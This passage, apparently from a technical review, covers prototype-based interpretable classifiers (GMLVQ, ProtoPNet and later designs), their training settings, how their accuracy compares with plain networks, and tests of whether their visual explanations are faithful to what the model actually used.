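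Correlated measurements cause more trouble. Suppose a pump has two thermometers that always agree, and Ω has one row. Entries of 0.8 and 0, or 0.4 and 0.4, produce the same output for every pump. The diagonal of Λ contains their squares, so the relevances are 0.64 and 0 in the first version and 0.16 and 0.16 in the second. Both versions fit the data equally well, so which one the builder gets may depend on the random starting values. Frénay, Hofmann and colleagues (2014), in *Valid interpretation of feature relevance for linear data mappings*, warned that coefficients can easily mark irrelevant measurements as relevant in such conditions.

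In *Inferring Feature Relevances from Metric Learning*, Schulz, Mokbel and colleagues (2015) tested GMLVQ on data whose useful features were known. Features 1 to 3 were noisy copies of one useful signal, feature 4 was a second useful signal, and features 5 and 6 were useless. GMLVQ made no errors on the training or test data, but its weights were misleading about which features mattered. They made feature 4 look the most important, features 1 and 3 half as important, and feature 2 as useless as features 5 and 6, even though any one of the three copies could have replaced the other two.

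Their remedy is to report a range of weights for each feature. Among all the weightings that treat the training data in the same way, they keep those with the smallest total weight and find each feature's lowest and highest weight. In the test, feature 4 had a high minimum, so the classifier needed it. Features 1 to 3 had minimums near zero and maximums as high as feature 4's, as replaceable features should. For a set of wines described by 256 infrared readings, every minimum was zero, so no single reading was indispensable. Removing the directions in which the training wines barely varied also cut the test error from 29% to 14%, because part of the original weighting had been noise.

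Lövdal and Biehl trained GMLVQ on the tumour data repeatedly, each time removing the direction the previous classifier had used. The second classifier was practically as accurate as the first, but its two most important measurements, numbers 4 and 14, had looked irrelevant in the first. Measurement 21 dominated in the third round. A hospital that dropped the seemingly irrelevant measurements after the first round would have lost the ones the second classifier relied on most. Only five of the 30 measurements had low relevance in all of the first four rounds.

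Other methods may not settle the ranking either. *New classification method for the dynamical state of galaxy clusters* applies relevance LVQ and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to the same clusters, and the 2026 paper notes that different techniques assign different relevances to the same sample. A low entry shows only that this classifier gives the measurement little direct weight. The measurement may still be informative, and the classifier may still use that information through a correlated column. An auditor who finds a near-zero weight on a patient's sex still has to check whether other measurements reveal it.

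Lövdal and Biehl found that with two classes, GMLVQ typically uses a single direction. The classifier then adds up the measurements with fixed weights and compares the total with each prototype's. In the tumour example, two tumours with the same total are at distance zero even if they differ greatly on all 30 measurements. Displaying a patient's 30 values beside the prototype's would encourage the doctor to compare things that play no part in the decision, so the display should show the weighted total too. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, consider it an oversimplification when the method eliminates too many directions, and add a penalty to counter this. For builders who instead want a short list of relevant measurements, *Regularization in Relevance Learning Vector Quantization Using l one Norms* (2013) uses a different penalty.

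### Settings and signs of failure

Training starts with scaling the measurements, which affects every later step. The usual method is the z-score, which subtracts a measurement's average and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training cases. Without scaling, the relevances depend on the choice of units. Recording birth weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its squared differences by a million, so an equivalent classifier would need a relevance a million times smaller. Relevances that change with the units are therefore a sign that the measurements were not scaled. The builder must also store the training averages and standard deviations and use them for every new input. If a second hospital calculated its own, and all its patients were sicker, the rescaling would make those patients look normal.

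The next choice is the number of prototypes per class. The error rate may not reveal that there are too few. With the two class averages as prototypes, the classifier gets all eight inspected pumps right, and the problem appears only with the new pump. To catch it earlier, builders should compare every prototype's distance to the nearest case of its own class with its distance to the nearest case of another class. The faulty average is 4.24 from the nearest faulty pump but only 2.24 from the nearest sound one. If there are too many prototypes, some are never the nearest to any case, and builders can find these by counting the cases nearest to each prototype. The galaxy study used five per class to allow for curved borders between classes, whereas Lövdal and Biehl gained little from using more than one once they had a learned distance.

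When each class has one prototype, the class average is a common starting point. Several prototypes can start from different real cases or from the centres of clusters. Nova and Estévez tested sensitivity to this choice by starting 15 prototypes per class near the middle of the whole dataset, where none of them belonged. The error was 6.7% for GLVQ and 11.4% for GMLVQ, a difference they attribute to overfitting, in which the learned distance fits quirks of the training cases that new cases don't share. A variant that moves all the prototypes at every step reduced the error to 2.9%. The builder can check for a bad start by training several times from different positions. If accuracy varies, it depends on where the prototypes start. If accuracy is steady but the prototypes or relevances vary, the classifier may be adequate while its explanation depends on chance.

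GMLVQ uses separate learning rates for the prototypes and the matrix, and the matrix's rate should be lower. Lövdal and Biehl started at 0.1 for the prototypes and 0.01 for the matrix, and made 30 passes through the data. Nova and Estévez started at 0.05 for the prototypes and used far smaller rates for the matrix. They also delayed the matrix's training, in one test by 500 of the 2,000 passes. They lowered the rates during training, and in their test on handwritten digits the prototypes' rate fell to a third of its starting value. If a rate is too high, the training loss jumps up and down and prototypes leave the range of the data. A rate that is too low barely reduces the loss and leaves the prototypes near their starting points, so the result is effectively a nearest-average classifier.

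Developers need to decide how to handle missing values before training begins. A well-known heart disease dataset marks a missing entry with −9. If the classifier treats that code as a measurement, two patients with the same gap look alike on that feature and very different from patients with a recorded value. Prototypes or relevances that respond to the code are the sign of this error. Leaving the missing entry out of the distance sum avoids the problem, but it shortens the patient's distances, so they can no longer be compared with those of a complete record or with a fixed cut-off.

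Ghosh and colleagues replace distance with the angle between the input and the prototype, calculated from whatever measurements are present. They convert the angle into a score from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). Using angles also limits the damage from rare classes, because a prototype that moves around a sphere can't keep getting farther away. But an angle ignores size, which is a serious drawback for a fault that shows itself by its severity. After z-scoring, the readings of a slightly warm pump and a dangerously overheated one point in the same direction if all their readings except temperature are average.

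### From tables of measurements to images

An expert can read an LVQ model directly when its inputs are a few dozen measurements that the expert knows by name. For example, an adrenal tumour test built with GMLVQ uses 32 steroid markers, and a specialist can check whether each marker's value in a prototype is plausible. With hundreds of correlated readings, as in the wine spectra, the prototypes still make sense as curves, but interpreting the relevances requires the ranges described above.

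Raw pixels are harder to work with. A handwritten digit of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 inputs, so Λ has 65,536 entries, and a reader cannot interpret the weight on a single pair of pixels. In the comparison by Nova and Estévez, GMLVQ misclassified 13.2% of such digits on average and GLVQ 8.3%, though GMLVQ's results varied widely between runs. A prototype digit can still look like a digit because the images are centred and similar in size. Photographs lack that regularity, and a 64 by 64 colour picture would give Λ about 151 million entries.

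The current answer is to place LVQ on top of a deep encoder. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trained an encoder with an ordinary linear output layer, froze it, and then replaced that layer with GLVQ. Each class had one prototype, which began as a random training image. Training changed the prototype's pixels, and the encoder turned the changed picture into a vector for comparison. On three image collections, they compared GLVQ with the original linear layer and with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that looks for the widest gap between classes. All three used the same encoder:

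| Accuracy | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (Imagenette) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| SVM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| GLVQ | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |

Prototypes therefore do at most about two percentage points worse than the better alternative. The encoders had only two or three convolutional layers, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to what a modern network could reach.

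The encoder harms readability more than accuracy. The distance now applies to its 16 or 64 output numbers, which have no names, so a doctor would learn nothing from a relevance matrix over them. Khan and colleagues count the prototypes as interpretable because they remain images, but stress that an unconstrained encoder can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the vector. As training adjusts a prototype's pixels, the picture might therefore still look like the dog it started from while its vector moves to where no real dog's would be.

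Adding a penalty on this kind of stretching when training some of the encoders, mainly to resist deliberate attacks, lowers GLVQ's accuracy on the larger photographs from 76.4% to 67.2%. As a simpler check, the builder can find the real training image whose vector is nearest to the prototype's and show the two side by side. If they look unrelated, the builder can use the real image as the prototype and measure the accuracy again.

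## Building a prototype network for images

ProtoPNet's part-prototypes can match a bird's head or wing wherever it appears in the image. Most later designs keep ProtoPNet's structure and change one component.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

Chen and colleagues took a standard image network, such as ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121, removed its final layer and used the rest as the encoder. The encoder starts with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each vector represents one patch of the picture, nominally 32 pixels square. A part-prototype is a vector of the same length and belongs to one class.

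For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to all 49 patch vectors and converts each distance into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps s finite when the distance is zero. The network then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so the score reflects the part's best match anywhere in the picture. To get a class's total, the network multiplies every prototype's score by a weight for that class and adds the results. The softmax function converts the totals into probabilities.

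Suppose species A and B have two prototypes each, a head and a wing, and a picture has only four patches. With ε = 0.0001, the squared distances and similarities might be:

| Prototype | Sky patch | Head patch | Wing patch | Branch patch | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.53 |
| Wing of A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Head of B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
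| Wing of B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.04 |

At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A's total is 3.53 + 2.40 − 0.5 × (1.47 + 3.04) = 3.68, and B's is 1.54, which gives A a probability of 89%. The wing looks more like B's, but the head match outweighs it. The last stage of training brings the negative weights close to zero, which changes the totals to 5.93 and 4.51 and A's probability to 81%.

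The similarity rises steeply as a match becomes nearly perfect. Reducing d² from 0.03 to 0.02 adds 0.39 to the similarity, while reducing it from 0.90 to 0.80 adds only 0.06. An exact match scores 9.21, more than A's head and wing together, so one patch can decide the result. Poor matches also add to the total. At d² = 1 the similarity is still 0.69, so a class with ten prototypes that all matched this badly would score 6.9. A high total therefore means little until the user compares it with the totals of the other classes.

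To show where a prototype matched, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the picture and draws the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. It finds the prototype's own picture in the same way. Both steps assume that each vector describes the pixels at its own position in the grid, an assumption that later tests put in doubt.

### Three stages of training

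In the first stage, the encoder and the prototypes learn together while the final weights stay fixed at 1 and −0.5. Training reduces the sum

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The clustering loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the correct class, averaged over the images. The separation loss, Sep, is minus the smallest squared distance between any patch and any prototype of a wrong class, averaged in the same way. If the bird in the example belongs to species A, its clustering loss is 0.03 and its separation loss is −0.05. Training therefore pulls the head patch and A's head prototype together and pushes the wing patch and B's wing prototype apart.

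Because the clustering loss depends only on the closest prototype, one good prototype per class can keep it low. No term in the sum prevents the other nine from duplicating the first or matching the background. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) name the quality and number of prototypes as the main open problem with such networks. The separation loss also has a drawback, because it penalises a prototype for matching the wings of two species, even though the wings may really be the same.

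The second stage is projection, which here replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own class.

The third stage freezes everything except the final weights. It minimizes the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of each weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty drives most of those weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues use this stage to keep the network from classifying a bird as species A largely because it lacks the features of species B. The optimization problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior solution. The builder can repeat the three stages several times.

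### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes the numbers that the network computes with, so it could change its classifications. Chen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it does not change a correct one. Take any number δ between 0 and 1, and let m be the number of prototypes per class. For a given image, the theorem assumes that:

- each prototype's nearest patch in the image stays the same after projection;
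- each prototype moves by only a small fraction of its distance to that patch (for the correct class, at most √(1+δ) − 1);
- every prototype of the correct class has a patch within a distance of √(1−δ);
- all classes have the same number of prototypes, with weights of 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the others.

The correct class's total then falls by at most

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

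and no other class's total rises by more than Δ. If the top two totals were at least 2Δ apart, the classification stays the same.

That margin is large. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always more than 2, so Δ is more than 0.69m however little the prototypes move. With ten prototypes per class, the top two totals must be more than 13.8 apart, or odds of over a million to one in favour of the top class. Even with two prototypes per class, the margin must exceed 2.77, and the bird in the example had a margin of 1.42. The theorem therefore applies only to images that the network already classified with near certainty. The weights also differ from those in the theorem when projection first takes place, because the weights between classes are still −0.5.

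An image outside these conditions may still keep its classification, since the bound allows for a much larger change than a small move usually causes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so a builder should record accuracy before and after projection, separately for each dangerous class. The theorem also covers only the classification, not whether the displayed patch contains the feature that a person sees in it.

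### Fewer prototypes

No user could check 2,000 prototypes for every photograph. ProtoTree (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020, *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, with one at each branching point. If d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch, a share e^(−d) of the image goes right ("present") and the rest goes left ("absent"). For example, if d is 0.1 at the first point, about 90% goes right. If d is 2.3 at the next point, about 90% of that goes left, so the leaf (end point) it reaches receives about 81% of the image. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the prediction is the average of the leaves' probabilities, weighted by the share of the image each leaf receives.

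A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes. After training, the program removes branches whose leaves favour no class, and about 202 prototypes remain. Following only the most probable path, which has at most nine steps, gives the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test images. Projection moved the prototypes by 0.002 on average and left accuracy at 82.2%.

The drawback is that the absence of a prototype counts as evidence. If a branch hides the bird's wing, the tree may treat the wing pattern as missing and send the bird down the wrong path. Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the top of the tree are harder to interpret, perhaps because a single patch there has to divide many species into two groups. One tree used a green leaf to tell a Gray Catbird from a Black Tern; the training photographs usually showed the tern against sky or water. Such a fault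 is easy to spot because the path is short.

ProtoPShare instead merges prototypes after ordinary ProtoPNet training. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) point out that the separation loss pushes similar-looking prototypes of different classes far apart in latent space, so distance is a poor guide to which ones to merge. They use scores instead, summing the squared differences between each pair's scores over all training images. The program merges the pairs with the smallest sums, adds their weights together and retrains the final layer. In one case it merged 18 prototypes from 17 classes, all showing a belly lighter than the wings.

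With a ResNet-34 encoder, merging 2,000 prototypes down to 400 gave an accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with only 400 from the start. Both figures are well below the 79.2% that Chen and colleagues reported for the full set. Merging also takes longer, because the builder must first train a complete ProtoPNet and then alternate between merging and retraining.

ProtoPool, described in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021), learns during training which prototypes the classes should share. Each class has up to ten slots, which draw on a common pool of 202 prototypes. Each slot starts with an equal probability for every prototype in the pool. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise and gradually sharpens the probabilities until one prototype has nearly all the probability. An extra loss penalizes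 assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same class. With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy, slightly better than ProtoPNet, which used eight times as many prototypes.

ProtoPool also changes the score by subtracting the average similarity over the whole picture from the highest one, so that prototypes represent small, distinctive features rather than the background. In one of the paper's examples, a striped wing has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, for a score of 5.58. The subtraction creates two problems that the display doesn't show. The score depends on every patch, so a change elsewhere in the picture can alter it even if the displayed patch stays the same. And a feature that covers the whole picture scores close to zero, which would be a serious fault in a classifier for diffuse lung disease. Because classes share prototypes, the example picture may also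 come from a different class than the one the network predicts.

### Movable parts, self-supervised parts and transformers

A ProtoPNet prototype is rigid. If it covers a 3 by 3 block of patches, the arrangement of those patches stays fixed, whatever the bird's pose. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) divides the block into nine parts that can each shift to a better position. The network scales all vectors to the same length and scores each part by the angle between its vector and the patch's. Each part can contribute at most 1/9 to a maximum score of 1, so one patch can't dominate the score as it can under the log formula. During training, a margin raises the scores of wrong-class prototypes, which forces the network to separate the classes more widely.

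Donnelly and colleagues reported the best accuracy of any prototype method at the time. However, their method needs an extra learned function that computes from the image where each part of the prototype should move. A user can see where the parts ended up but gets no explanation of why they moved there.

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, addresses a different fault, which it illustrates with drawings of children who are happy when the picture contains a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree try to give images of one class the same prototypes, so they may learn a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. They would classify the drawings correctly, but a user shown the sun as the example would misunderstand what the prototype responds to.

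PIP-Net therefore learns its parts before it learns the classes. Each of the encoder's output channels (768 with ConvNeXt-Tiny) serves as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. Softmax makes the channel values at each patch add up to 1. The program makes two altered versions of each training image, for example by changing the colours, that a person would still regard as the same picture. It then trains the encoder to assign matching patches to the same channel, using the loss −log(u · v), where u and v are the channel values of the two patches. With two channels, values of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a loss of 0.30. Values of (0.5, 0.5) in both versions are identical but give 0.69, so the loss also pushes each patch towards a single channel. A second loss penalises any channel that responds nowhere in a batch of images, because otherwise the encoder could assign every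 patch to the same channel.

PIP-Net learns the classes only after this, with final weights that can't be negative. During training, a modified score favours small weights, and more than 99% of the weights end up at zero. On average, the ConvNeXt-Tiny version keeps 495 prototypes and uses four of them to explain the predicted species.

Absent parts contribute almost nothing to a class's score, so a picture without familiar parts can score near zero for every class, and the network can then abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this on a network trained on cats and dogs, with thresholds set so that it accepted 95% of pet photographs. It still accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs. The safeguard is imperfect because the softmax makes each patch's values sum to 1 across the channels. An unfamiliar patch therefore scores low only if its values are spread over many channels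 or fall on channels with zero weight.

PIP-Net also omits projection. It shows users the training patches with the highest values on a channel, but these patches only illustrate the channel and aren't used in the calculation. The network doesn't count parts, so it can't separate classes that differ only in how many of a part they have.

ProtoViT (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) replaces the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer. This also produces a vector for each patch, but every vector can draw on the whole image from the first layer. Because this loosens the connection between a vector and its position, it is even more important to test where the evidence came from. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) classes ProtoViT among the designs whose prototypes correspond to real training patches. ProtoViT requires retraining the encoder, and *ProtoQuant* lists ProtoViT's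 accuracy on birds as 85.4%, compared with 86.9% for the plain transformer.

### Accuracy compared with the plain network

The standard test is CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Chen and colleagues tried six encoders on pictures cropped to the bird. With four of them, ProtoPNet was 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. With the other two, both older VGG networks, it was 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but also tripled the number of prototypes to read.

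The three encoders that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 72.7% and 75.7% on full photographs, four to six points lower than on cropped ones. The lower figures are more relevant to a builder who won't have a bounding box for cropping each image.

Two designs from 2026 come closer to the plain network's performance or exceed it. Janusz and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and learn a large "codebook" of prototypes to represent its patch vectors. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each class five fixed directions in the output space and trains the encoder in a single stage to align each bird image with its species' directions.

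| Design | Encoder | With prototypes | Plain network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 88.4% | Janusz and colleagues |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | 85.4% | 86.9% | Janusz and colleagues |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 82.5% | 84.5% | Janusz and colleagues |
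| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% | Janusz and colleagues |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | Janusz and colleagues |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 72.6% | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% | Carretero and colleagues |

OPAL scores 80.8%, compared with 72.6% for a plain ResNet-50. Carretero and colleagues trained both in the same way, so the gain is real under those conditions. But the plain ResNet-50 in the other paper scores 84.5%, presumably because the two groups trained it differently. The table suggests that a good prototype design is now between zero and two points less accurate than a well-trained plain network on this task. OPAL's directions are also fixed before training and don't correspond to any stored image, so it can't show a stored case as the basis for its comparison.

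ProtoTree's 82.2% and ProtoPool's best single-network figure, 85.5%, are harder to compare with the others because both used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. This gave them an advantage over encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

An independent repeat produced much lower figures. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained three designs with the same ResNet-50 encoder and 7 by 7 grid. ProtoPNet scored 70.2%, ProtoPool 67.3% and PIP-Net 74.0%. The researchers had expected a drop because their set-up differed from the original ones. PIP-Net, for instance, normally uses a finer 28 by 28 grid with this encoder. They also kept separate images for choosing settings, whereas the original studies had divided the data only into training and test images. Choosing settings on the test images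 makes results look better than they are. Anyone who adapts one of these designs to a new task should expect figures closer to the repeat's until they have tuned it.

### Number of prototypes, loss weights and repeat runs

No one has a reliable way to calculate the right number of prototypes. Carretero and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 per class on five image collections. Compared with the plain network, using one per class was on average a point less accurate, while using 3, 5 or 10 was on average 1.25 points more accurate. ProtoTree's accuracy on birds plateaued once the tree was nine levels deep. In ProtoQuant, a codebook of 4,000 did as well as one of 128,000. It is therefore reasonable to start with about five prototypes per class and increase the number until accuracy on held-out images stops rising. A class that varies a lot, like the pumps that fail in two ways, may need more than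 the others, but most of these designs give every class the same number.

Only some of the prototypes in memory affect any one decision. In the repeat by Schlinge and colleagues, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the best match for each bird. When Janusz and colleagues limited each class to its ten highest-weighted prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%, so a builder who wants short explanations should impose the limit before the last round of training.

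The loss weights need tuning for each dataset. If λ₁ is too low, prototypes stay far from any real patch, and accuracy drops at projection. If λ₂ is too high, prototypes avoid features that similar classes share, even useful ones. Nauta and colleagues weighted PIP-Net's matching loss at 5 and its other two losses at 2 each. Lin, whose network reached 81.6% with a DenseNet-161 encoder, found that a moderate weight on the loss that keeps prototypes distinct gave the best coverage of the bird's parts. Schlinge and colleagues kept the published loss weights for every dataset and tuned only the learning rates and training schedules, which may explain some of their low scores. They also had to start ProtoPNet's between-class weights at 0, because when the weights started at −0.5, the final stage failed to bring most of them to zero.

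The design of the score matters as much as its weights. When Carretero and colleagues changed a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny to keep only the highest value across patches instead of averaging over all of them, its accuracy on birds fell from 84.2% to 79.6%. Keeping only the maximum lets the network point to a single patch, but the rest of the design has to recover the lost accuracy.

Results also vary between training runs. The standard deviation of ProtoPNet's accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points over three runs in the original paper, but 1.3 over four runs in the repeat, where each run also used different training images. ProtoTree's was 0.7 over five runs. Differences of about a point between designs may therefore be due to chance. When Schlinge and colleagues removed the prototypes that ProtoPNet's pruning rule marks as probable background, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They took this as a sign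 that those prototypes contribute to the classification, but the drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

As with learning vector quantization, the explanations can vary between runs. In the repeat, PIP-Net kept an average of 858 prototypes for the same 200 species, with a standard deviation of 77. A builder should train the network at least five times and compare the prototypes for each dangerous class across runs. If one version relies on the edge of a tumour and another on the tissue around it, an expert has to decide which is medically sound before anyone chooses a version by its accuracy.

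## Checking that an explanation shows what the model used

An explanation from ProtoPNet or a related model presents the class score as a weighted sum of similarities, which is true by design. It also presents each similarity as coming from the boxed region of the image. Whether that is true depends on the encoder, and tests since 2023 have often found it to be false.

Anyone can check the sum with a calculator if the display lists every term, but short lists leave some out. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives the example of a penguin picture in which a royal penguin's beak scores 8, an emperor penguin's yellow neck patch scores 3 and every other prototype scores 2 or less. A display that shows only the beak is correct, but the classification also depends on no other prototype scoring higher, which the user can't check from that display. Adding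 a line that gives the combined contribution of all the omitted prototypes to each leading class would fix this.

### Why the box can be in the wrong place

To place the box, the program enlarges a 7 by 7 grid of similarities to 224 by 224 pixels, so 49 numbers become a smooth map of 50,176 values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this smoothness leads non-experts to believe the program has estimated the importance of every pixel.

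Enlarging the map also assumes that a vector in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the picture. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, using a two-layer network and a 3 by 3 pixel picture with only the top-left pixel lit. Each layer moves every value one step down and one step right, and the second layer then keeps only every other row and column. The lit value moves to the centre after the first layer and to the bottom right of a 2 by 2 grid after the second. The enlarged map therefore highlights the bottom right of the picture, which is empty.

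An encoder mixes information from many pixels into each vector. The pixels that can affect a vector are its receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues found that in most of the encoders used with ProtoPNet and its successors, the receptive field covers the whole picture. The lowest average was about 70% of the picture, for VGG19. Many pixels inside a receptive field may have very little influence, but a builder still can't assume that the evidence lies inside the box drawn on the picture.

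In a vision transformer, self-attention mixes information between image patches from the first layer on. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing in images of birds in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes of a bird's head or wing from the vector for a single body part. With DINOv3, a pretrained transformer, the vector for the wrong part predicted the attributes almost as well as the vector for the right one.

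Some of this could be because the colours of a species' head and wings are correlated in real birds. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared these results with those from a version that hides the other parts before encoding, so that no information can pass between parts. Hiding them substantially reduced the wrong part's advantage, so much of that advantage came from leakage, in which evidence from one region is attributed to another.

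### What earlier tests found

The simplest test is to delete the pixels that the explanation marks as important and check whether the similarity falls. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) deleted up to 2% of each picture, so that the pictures would still resemble the training data. On new bird photographs, deleting the pixels marked by ProtoTree's enlarged heatmaps left the similarity at 95% of its original value on average. Deleting those marked by prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the score back through the encoder's layers to the pixels, reduced it to 65%. For ProtoPNet the gap was smaller, with 71% remaining for the heatmaps and about 60% for PRP, probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a badly placed box would often land on the bird.

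A bad heatmap can also make a sound network look faulty. In enlarged heatmaps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background, compared with 0.5%, or a single prototype, when PRP was used. An auditor who finds that a ProtoTree seems to identify birds by a green leaf should therefore redraw the prototype with PRP before concluding that the network is at fault.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left the box alone and changed everything outside it. For each test photograph they took the best-matching prototype and searched for small pixel changes outside its box that would lower its similarity as much as possible. If the similarity came only from the box, nothing would happen. They also tried a repair, which trains the network on partly masked pictures and, for three of the four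 designs below, penalises it when masking everything outside the box changes the similarity map. (TesNet is a relative of ProtoPNet that projects each patch onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance.)

| Design | Similarity lost | Accuracy before and after the changes | Similarity lost, repaired network | Accuracy, repaired network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
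| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |

The repair did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the penalty lengthened training by about 40%. The figures for altered photographs are worst cases because a program searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary differences in background may have less effect. A low figure does not prove that a model is safe, because the search took only 40 small steps and a longer search might find more damaging changes.

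Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each pixel contributes to a similarity. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that pixel is added to a set of others, taken over all possible sets. The values of all pixels add up to the full effect. ProtoPFaith also drops ProtoPNet's logarithm, so the class total depends directly on the distances. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, removing pixels in order of importance changed the distance over 1,000 times as much when the order came from ProtoPFaith as when it came from the enlarged heatmaps. On chest X-rays, almost all of ProtoPNet's boxes lay in the background, while ProtoPFaith highlighted parts of the lungs, along with general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

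ProtoPFaith's maps are harder to read because they spread over most of the picture. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that, with a ResNet-50 encoder, deleting less than 2% of the pixels cut the average similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes by more than 80%. These results can both be true, because a few pixels may be essential to a match while thousands of others contribute a little. ProtoPFaith and PRP are also post hoc methods, which Rudin's argument was meant to make unnecessary. They explain one similarity instead of a whole decision, but they still need testing.

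Carmichael and colleagues instead limited how much of the picture each vector could depend on. Their model, PixPNet, takes its vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder, where receptive fields are smaller, and its display marks the exact pixels that each vector depends on. It classified 75.3% of uncropped bird photographs correctly with receptive fields averaging 9.7% of the picture, roughly a square of 70 by 70 pixels, and 79.8% with fields averaging 52.5%. Smaller fields therefore locate the evidence more precisely but reduce accuracy somewhat. The approach doesn't work for transformers, because attention connects all the patches from the first layer.

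### The isolation audit

For transformers, the most direct test so far is the isolation audit introduced in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026). The audit runs the transformer separately on each region credited in an explanation, removing all other patches from the input sequence so that attention cannot use information from them. It then classifies the image from the isolated regions and measures accuracy, first with the original weights and then after retraining the last layers under the same restriction.

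Two further measures use altered pictures. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence for region n in picture x, let xₙ be the picture with only region n left, and let x₋ₙ be the picture with only region n removed. Then

cross-part change = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

Suppose a bird's head scores 4 and its wing scores 2. If the head scores 3 and the wing scores 1 when each is the only part visible, the cross-part change is (1 + 1)/6, or 33%. If the head still scores 3 and the wing still scores 2 when the program paints over each part, the retained evidence is 5/6, or 83%. A model that used only the regions shown in its explanation would have a cross-part change of zero and little retained evidence.

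Tomczyk and colleagues audited six designs on the CUB-200-2011 bird dataset. They ran ProtoPNet on a small transformer. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT match prototypes to small neighbourhoods of patches, while PDiscoFormer and a design by Zhu and colleagues first divide the object into parts. SOP (Sum-of-Parts) encodes groups of features separately by design. The last two columns show results when pixels are removed by painting over them with the picture's mean colour.

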